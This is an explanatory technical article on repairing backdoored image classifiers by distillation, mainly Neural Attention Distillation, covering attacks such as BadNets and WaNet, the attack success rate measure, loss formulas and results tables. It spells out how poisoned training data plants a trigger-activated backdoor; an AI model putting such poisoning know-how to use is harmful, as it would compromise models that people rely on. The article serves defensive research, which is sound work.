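# Removing backdoors from neural networks by distillation across layers

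## Backdoors and the use of distillation to remove them

A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a particular pattern, phrase or transformation. On ordinary inputs the network performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so testing it on held-out data does not reveal the attack. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the attack for image classifiers at a time when many users had begun to pay others to train their networks, or to download trained ones. One of its backdoored networks recognised American traffic signs with nearly normal accuracy, but classified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a small sticker on them.

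The owner of such a network can discard it or try to repair it. One family of repair methods is based on knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The owner retrains the suspect network on a small set of images without the trigger, so that its outputs or internal activations move closer to those of a teacher. Most of the founding work appeared between 2021 and 2023 and concerns small image classifiers.

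### Planting a backdoor with poisoned data

The usual test case is a version of BadNets on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes. (Gu and colleagues themselves worked with handwritten digits and traffic signs.) Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, set it up as follows. The attacker takes 10% of the training images, overwrites nine pixels in the bottom-right corner of each with a 3 × 3 checkerboard of grey and white, and changes the label to class 0, which in CIFAR-10 is "airplane". Somebody then trains a network on the mixture in the ordinary way. Training minimises

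$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big[\ell(f(x),\,y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big[\ell(f(B(x)),\,y^{*})\big],$$

where $f$ is the network, $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss (cross-entropy), $B(x)$ is the image with the checkerboard on it and $y^{*}$ is the attacker's target class.

A frog with a checkerboard in the corner now carries the label "airplane". Nothing else in the picture predicts that label, so the easiest way to lower the second term is to treat the checkerboard as strong evidence for an airplane. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) showed how much the attack depends on false labels. When they put the trigger only on images that already belonged to the target class, the network could classify those images by their normal content and largely ignored the trigger. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack's success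 rate exceeded 50% for only one class. With false labels, Li and colleagues' network classified every triggered test image as the target class and still classified 85.65% of ordinary images correctly.

In the last convolutional layer of their traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was in the image. These neurons still affected the network after the researchers replaced its final layers and retrained them on Swedish signs. Its accuracy was then 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. In a network that had never been backdoored, the trigger lowered accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

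### The attacks that recur

Later experiments test repairs against a fairly stable set of attacks besides BadNets. The Trojan attack, published by another group in 2018, derives a small square trigger from the last fully connected layer of a trained network, then fine-tunes the network to add the backdoor. Blend, from Chen, Liu and colleagues' *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. On a face-recognition set of about 600,000 samples, about 50 poisoned ones gave it a success rate above 90%. Turner and colleagues' own clean-label attack distorts images of the target class until they are hard for a network to classify, then adds the trigger. The labels still look right to a human inspector, but the network learns to rely on the trigger. SIG, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi's *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training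 set corruption* (2019), adds faint sinusoidal stripes to images of the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. Refool, from *Reflection Backdoor* (2020), uses a superimposed reflection as the trigger. Nguyen and Tran's *WaNet* (2021) bends the image slightly with a fixed, smooth warp. It also trains the network on random warps with correct labels, so that only the chosen warp activates the backdoor.

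The table shows results before any repair. All rows but the last use Li and colleagues' settings. They ran Refool on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs with 43 classes, and the other attacks on CIFAR-10. The last row, WaNet, is Nguyen and Tran's own result on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, so its higher clean accuracy is due to the network, not the attack.

| Attack | Trigger | False labels | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
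|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3 × 3 checkerboard | yes | 10% | 100% | 85.65% |
| Trojan | 3 × 3 derived square | yes | 5% | 100% | 81.24% |
| Blend | noise over the whole image | yes | 10% | 99.97% | 84.95% |
| Clean-label | 3 × 3 grid plus distortion | no | 8% | 99.21% | 82.43% |
| SIG | sinusoidal stripes | no | 8% | 99.91% | 84.36% |
| Refool | reflection | no | 8% | 95.16% | 82.38% |
| WaNet | slight warp | yes | 10% | 99.55% | 94.15% |

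### The defender's position

The defender has a trained network from a source that may be dishonest. The defender can freely change the network's weights but has no access to the training run. The defender also has a clean set, which is a small collection of images without the trigger. Li and colleagues allow 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses 5,000 images, which don't need labels for the paper's own method. The defender does not know the trigger or the target class. A separate detection method may have led the defender to suspect a backdoor, but detection does not remove it.

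Without the trigger, the defender cannot measure whether the repair has worked; only a researcher who planted the backdoor can. The defender therefore has to choose every setting of the repair, including when to stop, using only accuracy on clean images.

### Two measures, and a floor under one of them

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's chosen answer. Turner and colleagues define it over images that do not belong to the target class to begin with:

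$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[f(B(x)) = y^{*} \,\big|\, y \neq y^{*}\big].$$

A good repair lowers the ASR and leaves clean accuracy unchanged. Researchers still use both measures in 2026. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) gives the same formula for image classifiers, and *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) applies them to language models.

The ASR excludes target-class images because a network that classifies them as the target class is correct. If the target class is airplane, for example, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images already belong to it, and including them would give even a clean network an ASR of about 10%.

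Even with the exclusion, a clean network does not score zero, because it makes ordinary mistakes and some of them land on the target class. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. Then

$$\frac{1 - 0.80}{9} \approx 2.2\%$$

of the non-airplane images come out as airplanes with no backdoor at work. Real errors are not so even. If "airplane" drew twice its share, perhaps from birds and ships, the figure would be 4.4%. The trigger can also do damage simply by covering or disturbing the picture. Gu and colleagues put their yellow-square trigger in front of an honest traffic-sign network, and its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%.

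So an ASR of 2% after one repair and 5% after another is weak evidence that the first is better, because the two networks may differ only in which classes they assign by ordinary error. A gap between 5% and 40% is much stronger evidence. The ASR floor also depends on the task. At the same 80% accuracy, it would be about 0.5% for GTSRB, which has 43 classes.

Measuring the floor directly is better than estimating it with this arithmetic. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a study of language models, proposes running the same triggered inputs through a clean model and reporting the difference between the two models' success rates. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) likewise computes both measures on a backdoored model and its clean counterpart. Where repair papers report only the ASR, readers have to estimate the floor themselves.

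### Fine-tuning, the repair without a teacher

The obvious way to use a clean set is fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the network on it with the ordinary classification loss. This is the baseline for every distillation method. Its results are inconsistent. In Li and colleagues' tests with 5% of the data, fine-tuning lowered the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 17.18% and that of SIG to 9.18%, but left Trojan at 71.76% and the clean-label attack at 75.08%. In Pang and colleagues' tests, with 5,000 images and a different network, it lowered BadNets to 9.70% but left the clean-label attack at 97.14%. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) describes experiments in which fine-tuning largely failed, whichever parameters the experimenters trained.

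Some of the successes may be due to the experimental set-up. Li and colleagues suspect that their data augmentation helped, since random cropping pads images with black edges that somewhat resemble a black-and-white trigger in the corner. Consistent with this, fine-tuning left an ASR of 90.77% when they moved the square to the centre of the image. However, padding does not explain why fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 12.65% when they dimmed the same central square to 80% of its brightness.

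### Distillation and its loss

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed distillation to compress large networks into small ones. A classifier ends in a list of scores, the logits $z_k$, one for each class, and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function. Distillation adds a temperature $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

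At $T = 1$ this is the normal output, and higher temperatures flatten it. For example, if the logits are 8 for airplane, 4 for bird and 0 for truck, the probabilities are about 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03% at $T = 1$, and 67%, 24% and 9% at $T = 4$. The ranking stays the same, but the teacher's probabilities for bird and truck are now large enough for the airplane's greater resemblance to a bird than to a truck to affect training.

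The student sees the same image, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \sum_k p_k^{\text{teacher}} \log \frac{p_k^{\text{teacher}}}{p_k^{\text{student}}}.$$

The divergence is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as they differ more. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from the divergence only by a term that does not depend on the student. They found it useful to add the ordinary loss on the true labels, with a smaller weight, and to multiply the distillation term by $T^2$, because its gradients shrink as $1/T^2$. At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to minimizing the squared error between the student's and teacher's logits.

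In distillation meant to repair a suspect network, the student usually has the same architecture as the teacher, rather than a smaller one, and starts from some or all of the suspect network's weights. The teacher may be a fine-tuned copy of the suspect network, as in Li and colleagues' Neural Attention Distillation, or the suspect network itself, as in Pang and colleagues' method.

### Feature maps, attention maps and attention weights

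A student can imitate the outputs of a teacher's earlier layers as well as its final logits. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a feature map $F$, a block of activations with $C$ channels, each a grid of $H \times W$ positions. Each channel responds to a kind of local pattern. The last group of layers in Li and colleagues' small network has 64 channels.

An attention map condenses that block into a single grid. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016), in *Paying More Attention to Attention*, introduced such maps into distillation and improved student networks by making them reproduce a stronger teacher's maps. A common form adds up the strength of activation at each position over all channels:

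$$A_{h,w} = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_{i,h,w}|^{p},$$

with $p = 1$ or $p = 2$; some versions take the average instead of the sum. The map keeps where the layer responds and discards which channels did the responding. In the BadNets example it makes the backdoor visible. Li and colleagues plotted the maps for a triggered image, and in the backdoored network the activation was concentrated on the corner with the checkerboard.

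The word "attention" has a different meaning in a transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. There, each token or image patch draws on the others in proportions, called attention weights, that the network computes from the input using learned parameters. Changing these weights changes the network's output. An attention map in a convolutional network is a summary that a researcher calculates from the activations, and no later layer uses it, so a result about one kind of attention may not hold for the other.

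### What the clean set leaves out

All of these losses, whether or not they use a teacher, are computed on clean images, which never contain the checkerboard trigger. Two networks could therefore produce identical logits on every clean image and still respond differently to an image with the trigger.

The difficulty also appears in the updates to individual weights. Let $a_j$ be the output of a neuron that fires only for the checkerboard. The gradient of a loss with respect to the weight from that neuron to neuron $k$ in the next layer is $\delta_k a_j$, where $\delta_k$ is the error signal at neuron $k$. On a clean image $a_j = 0$, so the weight gets no update. The neuron's incoming weights get none either if it uses the common rectifier function, which passes no gradient while its output is zero. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) gives this as the reason that fine-tuning barely changes backdoor neurons,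 and *BAN* (2024) also notes that clean data does not activate the backdoor. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) adds that a backdoored network already fits clean images well, so little error remains to change the weights. The argument applies most clearly to neurons that respond only to the trigger. Li and colleagues suspect that benign and backdoor neurons are heavily mixed in their small network, which would allow training on clean images to affect the backdoor somewhat.

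Pang and colleagues start from the same premise, that clean images do not activate the backdoor in the teacher, and conclude that the student will learn the teacher's normal behaviour but not its response to the trigger. That is plausible if the student starts without the backdoor. But a student that starts as a copy of the suspect network already has it, and the teacher's outputs on clean images provide no direct training signal to remove it.

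A student can learn things from its teacher that the training images don't show. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the digits on which a student learned from its teacher. After they corrected a single bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to 3 on images of other digits. A student might similarly learn from a clean teacher to ignore the checkerboard, or from a backdoored teacher to respond to it, although a checkerboard has much less in common with ordinary photographs than a 3 has with an 8. Li and colleagues nevertheless report that attention matching on 2,500 clean images brought the ASR of the BadNets example below 5%, while fine-tuning on the same images reduced it only to 17%. It is not obvious why imitating a teacher on images without the trigger should change what the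 network does when the trigger is present.

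## Matching attention maps layer by layer

That result comes from Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which Li and colleagues published in 2021. NAD adds one term to the fine-tuning loss and requires only the suspect network and a clean set. Researchers still use it as a baseline for newer defences.

### The procedure

The defender carries out three steps.

1. Copy the suspect network and fine-tune the copy on the clean set. The result is the teacher.
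2. Freeze the teacher, so that its weights no longer change.
3. Take the original suspect network, which still has the whole backdoor, as the student. Run each clean image through both networks, compare their attention maps at several depths, and update the student so that it classifies the image correctly and its maps move closer to the teacher's.

The defender keeps the student and discards the teacher, even though the teacher has already had a round of fine-tuning and the student has not. Li and colleagues also tried other pairings, but this is their standard one.

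Li and colleagues use WRN-16-1, a small residual network with 16 layers and about 200,000 parameters. A residual network is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to its input. They compute one attention map after each of WRN-16-1's three groups of blocks. On CIFAR-10 the three maps have 32 × 32, 16 × 16 and 8 × 8 positions, so the later ones are coarser.

The student trains for 10 epochs (passes through the clean set) in batches of 64 images, which comes to only about 390 updates with 2,500 images. The learning rate starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold after every two epochs, so most of the change to the weights happens in the first four epochs. Li and colleagues also crop and flip the images at random and apply Cutout, which blanks out a random square.

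### The loss

The attention operator $A$ condenses a feature map into an attention map. Li and colleagues tried the sum of $|F_i|^p$ over the channels $i$, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis had used, and the mean, each with $p = 1$ and $p = 2$. A larger $p$ gives more weight to the positions with the strongest activations. The main experiments use the sum of squares.

The loss at layer $l$ compares the student's map with the teacher's after dividing each by its own length:

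$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}^{\,l} = \left\| \frac{A(F_T^{\,l})}{\|A(F_T^{\,l})\|_2} - \frac{A(F_S^{\,l})}{\|A(F_S^{\,l})\|_2} \right\|_2 .$$

The subscripts $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student, and $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Because of the division, the loss depends only on the pattern of activation across the image, not its overall strength. If every activation in the student were three times as large as in the teacher, the loss would be zero. Zagoruyko and Komodakis stress that this normalisation is important for successful training. Since the entries of an attention map are never negative, the loss at one layer lies between 0, for identical patterns, and $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, for patterns with no active position in common.

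The full training loss adds the ordinary classification loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(F_S(x),\,y) + \beta \sum_{l=1}^{K} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}}^{\,l}\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the clean set, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is cross-entropy, $K$ is the number of residual groups (three here) and $\beta$ is a weight that the defender chooses. With $\beta = 0$ this is plain fine-tuning.

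When training begins, the student is identical to the suspect network, and the teacher is a fine-tuned copy of that network. The attention term therefore initially measures how much fine-tuning changed the attention maps on clean images. If fine-tuning had not changed them, the term would start at zero and give the student nothing to imitate.

### A worked example

Take a layer with two channels and only four positions, and use the sum of squares.

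| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, channel 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Teacher, channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Teacher's map** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Student, channel 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Student, channel 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Student's map** | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |

The two networks differ in a single activation, which is 1 in the teacher and 3 in the student. The length of the teacher's map is $\sqrt{16+4+16+4} \approx 6.32$ and that of the student's is $\sqrt{16+4+16+100} \approx 11.66$. Division gives

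$$(0.632,\ 0.316,\ 0.632,\ 0.316) \quad\text{and}\quad (0.343,\ 0.171,\ 0.343,\ 0.857),$$

and the loss is

$$\sqrt{0.289^2 + 0.145^2 + 0.289^2 + 0.541^2} \approx 0.69.$$

The normalised maps differ at all four positions, because the strong activation at position 4 lowers the share of the other three. Training can reduce the loss by weakening that activation or by strengthening the others. If the 3 became a 1, the loss would be zero. It would also be zero if the student had the teacher's values with the two channels swapped, since the map does not record which channel was active.

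With power $p = 1$, the maps are (2, 2, 2, 2) and (2, 2, 2, 4), and the loss is only 0.33. Squaring the activations roughly doubles the loss because the maps differ in the strongest activation.

NAD makes every such comparison on a clean image. Position 4 might be the corner where the trigger would go, but it contributes to the loss only to the extent that the student is active there on clean images.

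### The main experiment

Li and colleagues tested NAD on the six attacks described earlier, from BadNets to Refool, using 5% of the clean training data. They compared it with three other repair methods that used the same data. The first was fine-tuning with the same augmentation. The second was fine-pruning, which removes the channels that respond least to clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. They pruned the last convolutional layer and chose how many channels to remove so that clean accuracy matched NAD's. The third was mode connectivity repair (Zhao et al., 2020), which trains a curve between two networks through the space of possible weights, then uses a network from partway along it. Here both ends of the curve were the suspect network, and the curve took 100 epochs to train.

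The columns for the four methods give the ASR after repair, in per cent.

| Attack | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode connectivity repair | NAD | Clean accuracy after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 | 81.17 |
| Trojan | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 | 79.16 |
| Blend | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 | 81.68 |
| Clean-label | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 | 80.34 |
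| SIG | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 | 81.95 |
| Refool | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 | 80.73 |
| Average | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 | 80.83 |
| Average accuracy lost (points) | 2.89 | 3.00 | 3.69 | 2.66 | |

Before any repair, the average attack success rate was 99.04%. NAD reduced it to 7.22% and lowered accuracy slightly less than the other three methods did. Mode connectivity repair did slightly better on BadNets and SIG, but by less than one point, which is too small a difference to mean much.

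The Trojan, Blend and clean-label attacks account for more than four-fifths of NAD's average advantage over fine-tuning. On SIG, where fine-tuning already worked fairly well, NAD's advantage was less than seven points. NAD did worst on Trojan, where about one triggered image in five was still classified as the attacker intended. Without Trojan, NAD's average attack success rate would be 4.74%.

The comparison with fine-tuning also shows that the student can end up with a weaker backdoor than its teacher. The teacher was fine-tuned in much the same way as the baseline, so its ASR on the clean-label attack was probably near 75%, while the student's was 9.18%. Simple copying would not produce this result, so any explanation of NAD has to account for it.

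Li and colleagues also plotted attention maps for triggered images after each repair. For BadNets, fine-tuning, mode connectivity repair and NAD all left almost no activation in the trigger's corner in the last group of layers. For the clean-label attack, only mode connectivity repair and NAD did so. These results broadly agree with the success rates. Li and colleagues suggest using the maps to judge how well a defence has worked, but a defender without the trigger has no triggered images to plot.

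They ran several further tests:

- To see how much data augmentation does by itself, they tested two kinds separately. Cutout alone left an average ASR of 59.80%, and Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, left 69.69%. Augmentation therefore does not explain NAD's result, but its details matter a good deal. In this test Cutout with a 3 × 3 patch left SIG at 99.95%, while the fine-tuning baseline, which combined a larger patch with cropping and flipping, had reduced it to 9.18%.
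- They retrained the suspect network on images that carried the actual trigger and had correct labels. This gives the defender knowledge that is normally unavailable, and it reduced BadNets to 3.91%, about the same as NAD. On the clean-label attack it left 25.23%, much more than NAD's 9.18%. With a trigger that a recovery method had estimated, the figure was 31.23%.
- They ran NAD on the BadNets square in the centre of the image, where most CIFAR-10 objects are. They expected this position to make attention matching less effective, because the trigger would shift activation only slightly. At full brightness, where fine-tuning had failed, NAD reduced the ASR to 5.83%. At three dimmer settings it left between 3.98% and 4.92%.
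- They planted a backdoor that moves every class to the next one, so that there is no single target. NAD lowered its ASR from 79% to 9.7%.

The results are strong for a method that needs a few hundred updates, but they come from one small network and mostly from one dataset. They are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. The ASR for BadNets is 4.77% in the paper's main comparison but 3.81% in its comparison with augmentation, and the ASR for Blend is 4.04% in the first and 3.04% in the second.

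Later researchers judged the method less favourably. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, wrote that NAD leaves a non-negligible ASR and lowers accuracy, and proposed also matching the relations between attention maps. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) confirms that NAD works against the original trigger on a larger network, ResNet-18, with an ASR of 7.86% to 10.43% after repair across four attacks. But other triggers that the researchers constructed still succeeded 63% to 85% of the time.

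### Four attention operators, epoch by epoch

To choose an operator, Li and colleagues tested four versions by running NAD against BadNets and measuring the network after each of the first five epochs. Each cell gives the ASR, then clean accuracy, in per cent. Before repair, the ASR was 100 and clean accuracy was 85.86.

| Epoch | Mean, $p=1$ | Sum, $p=1$ | Mean, $p=2$ | Sum, $p=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
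| 1 | 11.81 / 66.72 | 9.38 / 68.81 | 1.98 / 47.52 | 1.36 / 47.25 |
| 2 | 16.34 / 79.92 | 10.82 / 79.34 | 8.86 / 78.14 | 9.81 / 77.91 |
| 3 | 13.86 / 81.83 | 7.67 / 81.69 | 4.50 / 81.00 | 5.12 / 81.12 |
| 4 | 14.16 / 81.90 | 8.39 / 81.38 | 5.96 / 80.67 | 5.80 / 80.83 |
| 5 | 12.28 / 81.50 | 6.89 / 81.46 | 4.60 / 81.30 | 4.21 / 81.55 |

All four versions first damage the network and then let it recover. After one epoch with squared activations, the ASR is below 2%, but the network misclassifies more than half of ordinary images. As its accuracy returns in the second epoch, the ASR rises to 9% or 10%. The ASR falls again in the third epoch, when the learning rate drops from 0.1 to 0.01. So a very low ASR early in training can simply mean that the network is no longer working properly.

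Li and colleagues conclude that the sum of squares gives the best overall result. The table doesn't support a choice between the sum and the mean, however. The mean is the sum divided by the number of channels, and that constant disappears when the loss divides each map by its length:

$$\frac{A/C}{\|A/C\|_2} = \frac{A}{\|A\|_2}.$$

The sum and the mean therefore give identical losses for the same $p$. But with $p = 1$, the two runs ended at 12.28% and 6.89%. Unless the code differs from the published formula, this gap of 5.39 points is due to chance, from factors such as the order of the images and the random crops.

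This gives a rough idea of how much NAD's results vary between runs, and it also weakens the case for squaring. After five epochs, the two runs with $p = 1$ averaged 9.6% and the two with $p = 2$ averaged 4.4%, but the two runs with $p = 1$ differed from each other by about as much. Still, both squared runs were below both unsquared runs from the second epoch onwards, so squaring may well help. If it does, that could be partly because it makes the loss larger, as in the worked example, which would have much the same effect as raising $\beta$.

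The choice of operator hardly matters in ordinary distillation. When Zagoruyko and Komodakis used attention maps to train a small network on CIFAR-10, its median test error over five runs fell from 8.77% to 7.99%, 7.93% and 8.09% for sums with $p$ equal to 1, 2 and 4. They also found that matching a single group of layers worked nearly as well as matching all three, with errors of 8.11%, 7.96% and 7.97% for the separate groups and 7.93% for all three. Their experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show which layers matter for removing a backdoor.

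### Choosing beta without the trigger

The weight $\beta$ determines how strongly the student is pushed to match the teacher's maps. In Li and colleagues' tests, larger values removed more of the backdoor but eventually damaged the network, which lost more than 50% of its clean accuracy at $\beta = 50{,}000$. They set $\beta$ separately for each attack, after a coarse search in which they could observe both the ASR and accuracy. For the square in the centre of the image, for example, they used 20,000 at full brightness and 10,000 at the dimmer settings.

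These values of $\beta$ look very large beside a cross-entropy of about 2.3, the loss of a network that guesses evenly among ten classes. With $\beta = 10{,}000$, an attention loss of 0.01 would add 100 to the total. The values are probably this large because of how the code averages the loss. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also start from 1,000, but they divide it by the number of positions in the map and by the batch size, which gives 0.12 for an 8 × 8 map and a batch of 128 images. A value of $\beta$ from one implementation therefore can't be reused in another without checking what each loss is already divided by.

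The larger problem is that a defender cannot choose $\beta$ as Li and colleagues did, because measuring the ASR requires the trigger. They propose raising $\beta$ until clean accuracy drops below an acceptable level, which requires only clean images. A defender might try 500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on, and keep the last network that was still accurate enough. Each attempt takes only a few hundred updates, so the search requires little compute.

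The rule depends on the assumption that a larger $\beta$ always weakens the backdoor, which Li and colleagues infer from their curves for the six attacks. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025), a study of networks that classify graphs, provides some support. It varied the weights of its attention loss and a companion loss from 0.2 to 1.8 against one attack, and larger weights removed more of the backdoor. It nevertheless recommends moderate values.

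Even if the assumption holds, the rule depends on clean accuracy, which is hard to measure precisely with so few images. If the defender sets aside 500 of the 2,500 for testing, an accuracy of 81% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and NAD lowered accuracy by only 2.66 points on average. Testing both networks on the same images reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. The rule also doesn't measure how much of the backdoor remains. In the main experiment, NAD lowered accuracy by 4.48 points on BadNets and left an ASR of 4.77%, while on Trojan it lowered accuracy by 2.08 points and left an ASR of 19.63%. A defender who saw only the accuracies might well think the Trojan repair was the better one. A larger $\beta$ might have improved that repair, but the defender would have no particular reason to try one.

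Li and colleagues recommend stopping training once accuracy on held-out clean images no longer improves, at around the fifth epoch. When they continued for 20 epochs, the student began to overfit to its teacher, which still had part of the backdoor. Repeating the whole procedure up to five times did not help either, and in some cases raised the attack success rate by about two points.

Li and colleagues conclude that their method works without exhaustive tuning. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), who organise BackdoorBench, a benchmark that runs many attacks against many defences, are more sceptical about defences in general. They argue in the *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* that most settings have no rule for choosing them and no suggested range, and that good values may change with the dataset, the network and the attack. They think searching for the best settings would make comparisons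 misleading, because nobody could repeat that search in practice. They count sensitivity to settings as part of a defence's performance.

They therefore used the same NAD settings for every attack: 10 epochs of fine-tuning for the teacher, squared activations, and weights of 500, 1,000 and 1,000 for the three layers. These separate weights replace the single $\beta$ in the published formula, and BackdoorBench's *defense.nad* documentation lists all three as user options. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* also used weights of 500 and 1,000 on all three of its datasets. *CBPF* (2024), which compares NAD with its own defence, adjusted the weights to suit a different network. It gave the first two layers a weight of 0 and the last two 1,000 each, and trained for 70 epochs on CIFAR-10.

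Results for NAD in later papers thus come from quite different versions of the method. Li and colleagues achieved their average of 7.22% when they could adjust $\beta$ to each attack. A benchmark with fixed weights is closer to what a defender would get by running the released code unchanged, although a poor result may be due to the weights rather than to attention matching itself.

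## Where the clean teacher comes from and how much clean data it needs

The standard teacher in NAD is a fine-tuned copy of the suspect network. In Li and colleagues' tests, the attack success rate after fine-tuning still averaged 37.36%, so this teacher may pass part of the backdoor on to the student. A teacher that never had a backdoor would avoid this problem, but the defender would have to train it on the same few thousand images or get it from somewhere else.

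### Four pairings of teacher and student

Li and colleagues compared four pairings on CIFAR-10, drawn from the backdoored network, a fine-tuned copy of it, and a network trained from scratch on 5% of the data.

- **Fine-tuned teacher, backdoored student.** This is the standard pairing, which left an average ASR of 7.22%.
- **Backdoored teacher, fine-tuned student.** The ASR fell only slightly. The attention loss here pulls the student back towards the network as it was before fine-tuning.
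- **Fine-tuned teacher, fine-tuned student.** The ASR fell drastically.
- **Teacher from scratch, backdoored student.** The average ASR fell by more than 80%, and the result on Trojan was better than with the standard pairing. But the student lost much more clean accuracy.

The result for two fine-tuned networks is hard to explain as imitation. If teacher and student were the same fine-tuned copy, their attention maps were identical at the start and the attention loss was zero. Only the classification loss could then change the student, and the attention loss would pull it back towards a network that still had part of the backdoor. The extra training might account for some of the improvement, but Li and colleagues found several rounds of plain fine-tuning on BadNets no better than one.

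### Weak teachers with no backdoor

A network trained from scratch on only clean images cannot have learned the trigger, but 2,500 images are too few to train a good classifier. The teachers Li and colleagues trained this way classified only 61% to 65% of clean test images correctly.

The teacher need not have the same architecture as the student. An attention map has no channels, so two networks can be compared as long as their maps have the same height and width. Li and colleagues tried five teachers against BadNets, all with the usual WRN-16-1 as the student. In names like this, the first number is the number of layers and the second is a multiplier for the number of channels. Xia and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2022 against the clean-label attack. The table shows NAD's results in both experiments as percentages.

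| Attack | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | ASR after NAD | Clean accuracy after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | WRN-10-2 | 63.78 | 4.68 | 78.36 |
| BadNets | WRN-16-1 | 61.21 | 4.55 | 74.53 |
| BadNets | WRN-16-2 | 64.25 | 3.04 | 78.68 |
| BadNets | WRN-40-1 | 63.35 | 2.95 | 78.87 |
| BadNets | WRN-40-2 | 64.53 | 3.74 | 79.07 |
| Clean-label | WRN-10-1 | 62.31 | 5.96 | 60.46 |
| Clean-label | WRN-16-1 | 67.51 | 6.16 | 64.76 |
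| Clean-label | WRN-16-2 | 68.93 | 7.98 | 66.63 |
| Clean-label | WRN-40-2 | 69.01 | 8.08 | 67.15 |

Before repair, the BadNets network had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% and an accuracy of 85.65%. The clean-label network had an ASR of 45.94% and an accuracy of 82.43%, so its backdoor was already weak.

Every teacher reduced the ASR to below 10%, and some of these values are about as low as a clean network's would be. A clean network with 78.87% accuracy would misclassify 2.3% of images from other classes as the target class if its errors were evenly spread, and the student taught by WRN-40-1 misclassified 2.95% this way. Xia and colleagues observe that the ASR stayed higher with larger teachers, but the differences are about two percentage points, and Li and colleagues' results show no such trend.

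The student lost more accuracy in one experiment than in the other. In Li and colleagues' tests, it lost between 6.6 and 11.1 points, compared with 4.5 with a fine-tuned teacher. It still finished 13 to 16 points above its teacher, so it must have kept much of what it had already learned. In Xia and colleagues' tests, the student lost between 15 and 22 points and finished two or three points below its teacher. Their own method, ARGD, which also matches the relations between attention maps at different depths, did better with the same four teachers, leaving an ASR of 4.55% to 5.46% and an accuracy of 70.78% to 76.45%.

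Since such weak teachers suffice, comparing them with fine-tuned teachers helps show whether the backdoor remaining in a fine-tuned teacher matters. On BadNets, a teacher trained from scratch with the student's architecture left an ASR of 4.55%, and the fine-tuned teacher left 4.77%, so the remaining backdoor made little difference. It may have mattered on Trojan, where the teacher trained from scratch did better.

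The results also show that the teacher doesn't need to perform the task well. It might only need to give the student attention maps that the backdoor hasn't influenced. Or almost any strong pull away from the student's current maps might disrupt the backdoor, while the classification loss restores ordinary accuracy. Testing an untrained teacher would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues' teachers had all been trained on clean images.

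### From 1% to 20% of the training data

More clean images make a better teacher and give the student more to learn from. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the average ASR after NAD was 35.93% with 1% of the training data (500 images for CIFAR-10), 7.22% with 5%, and close to zero with 20%. Mode connectivity repair also came close to zero with 20%. Fine-tuning improved a great deal, but its ASR remained about ten points higher, while fine-pruning gained almost nothing from data beyond 5%.

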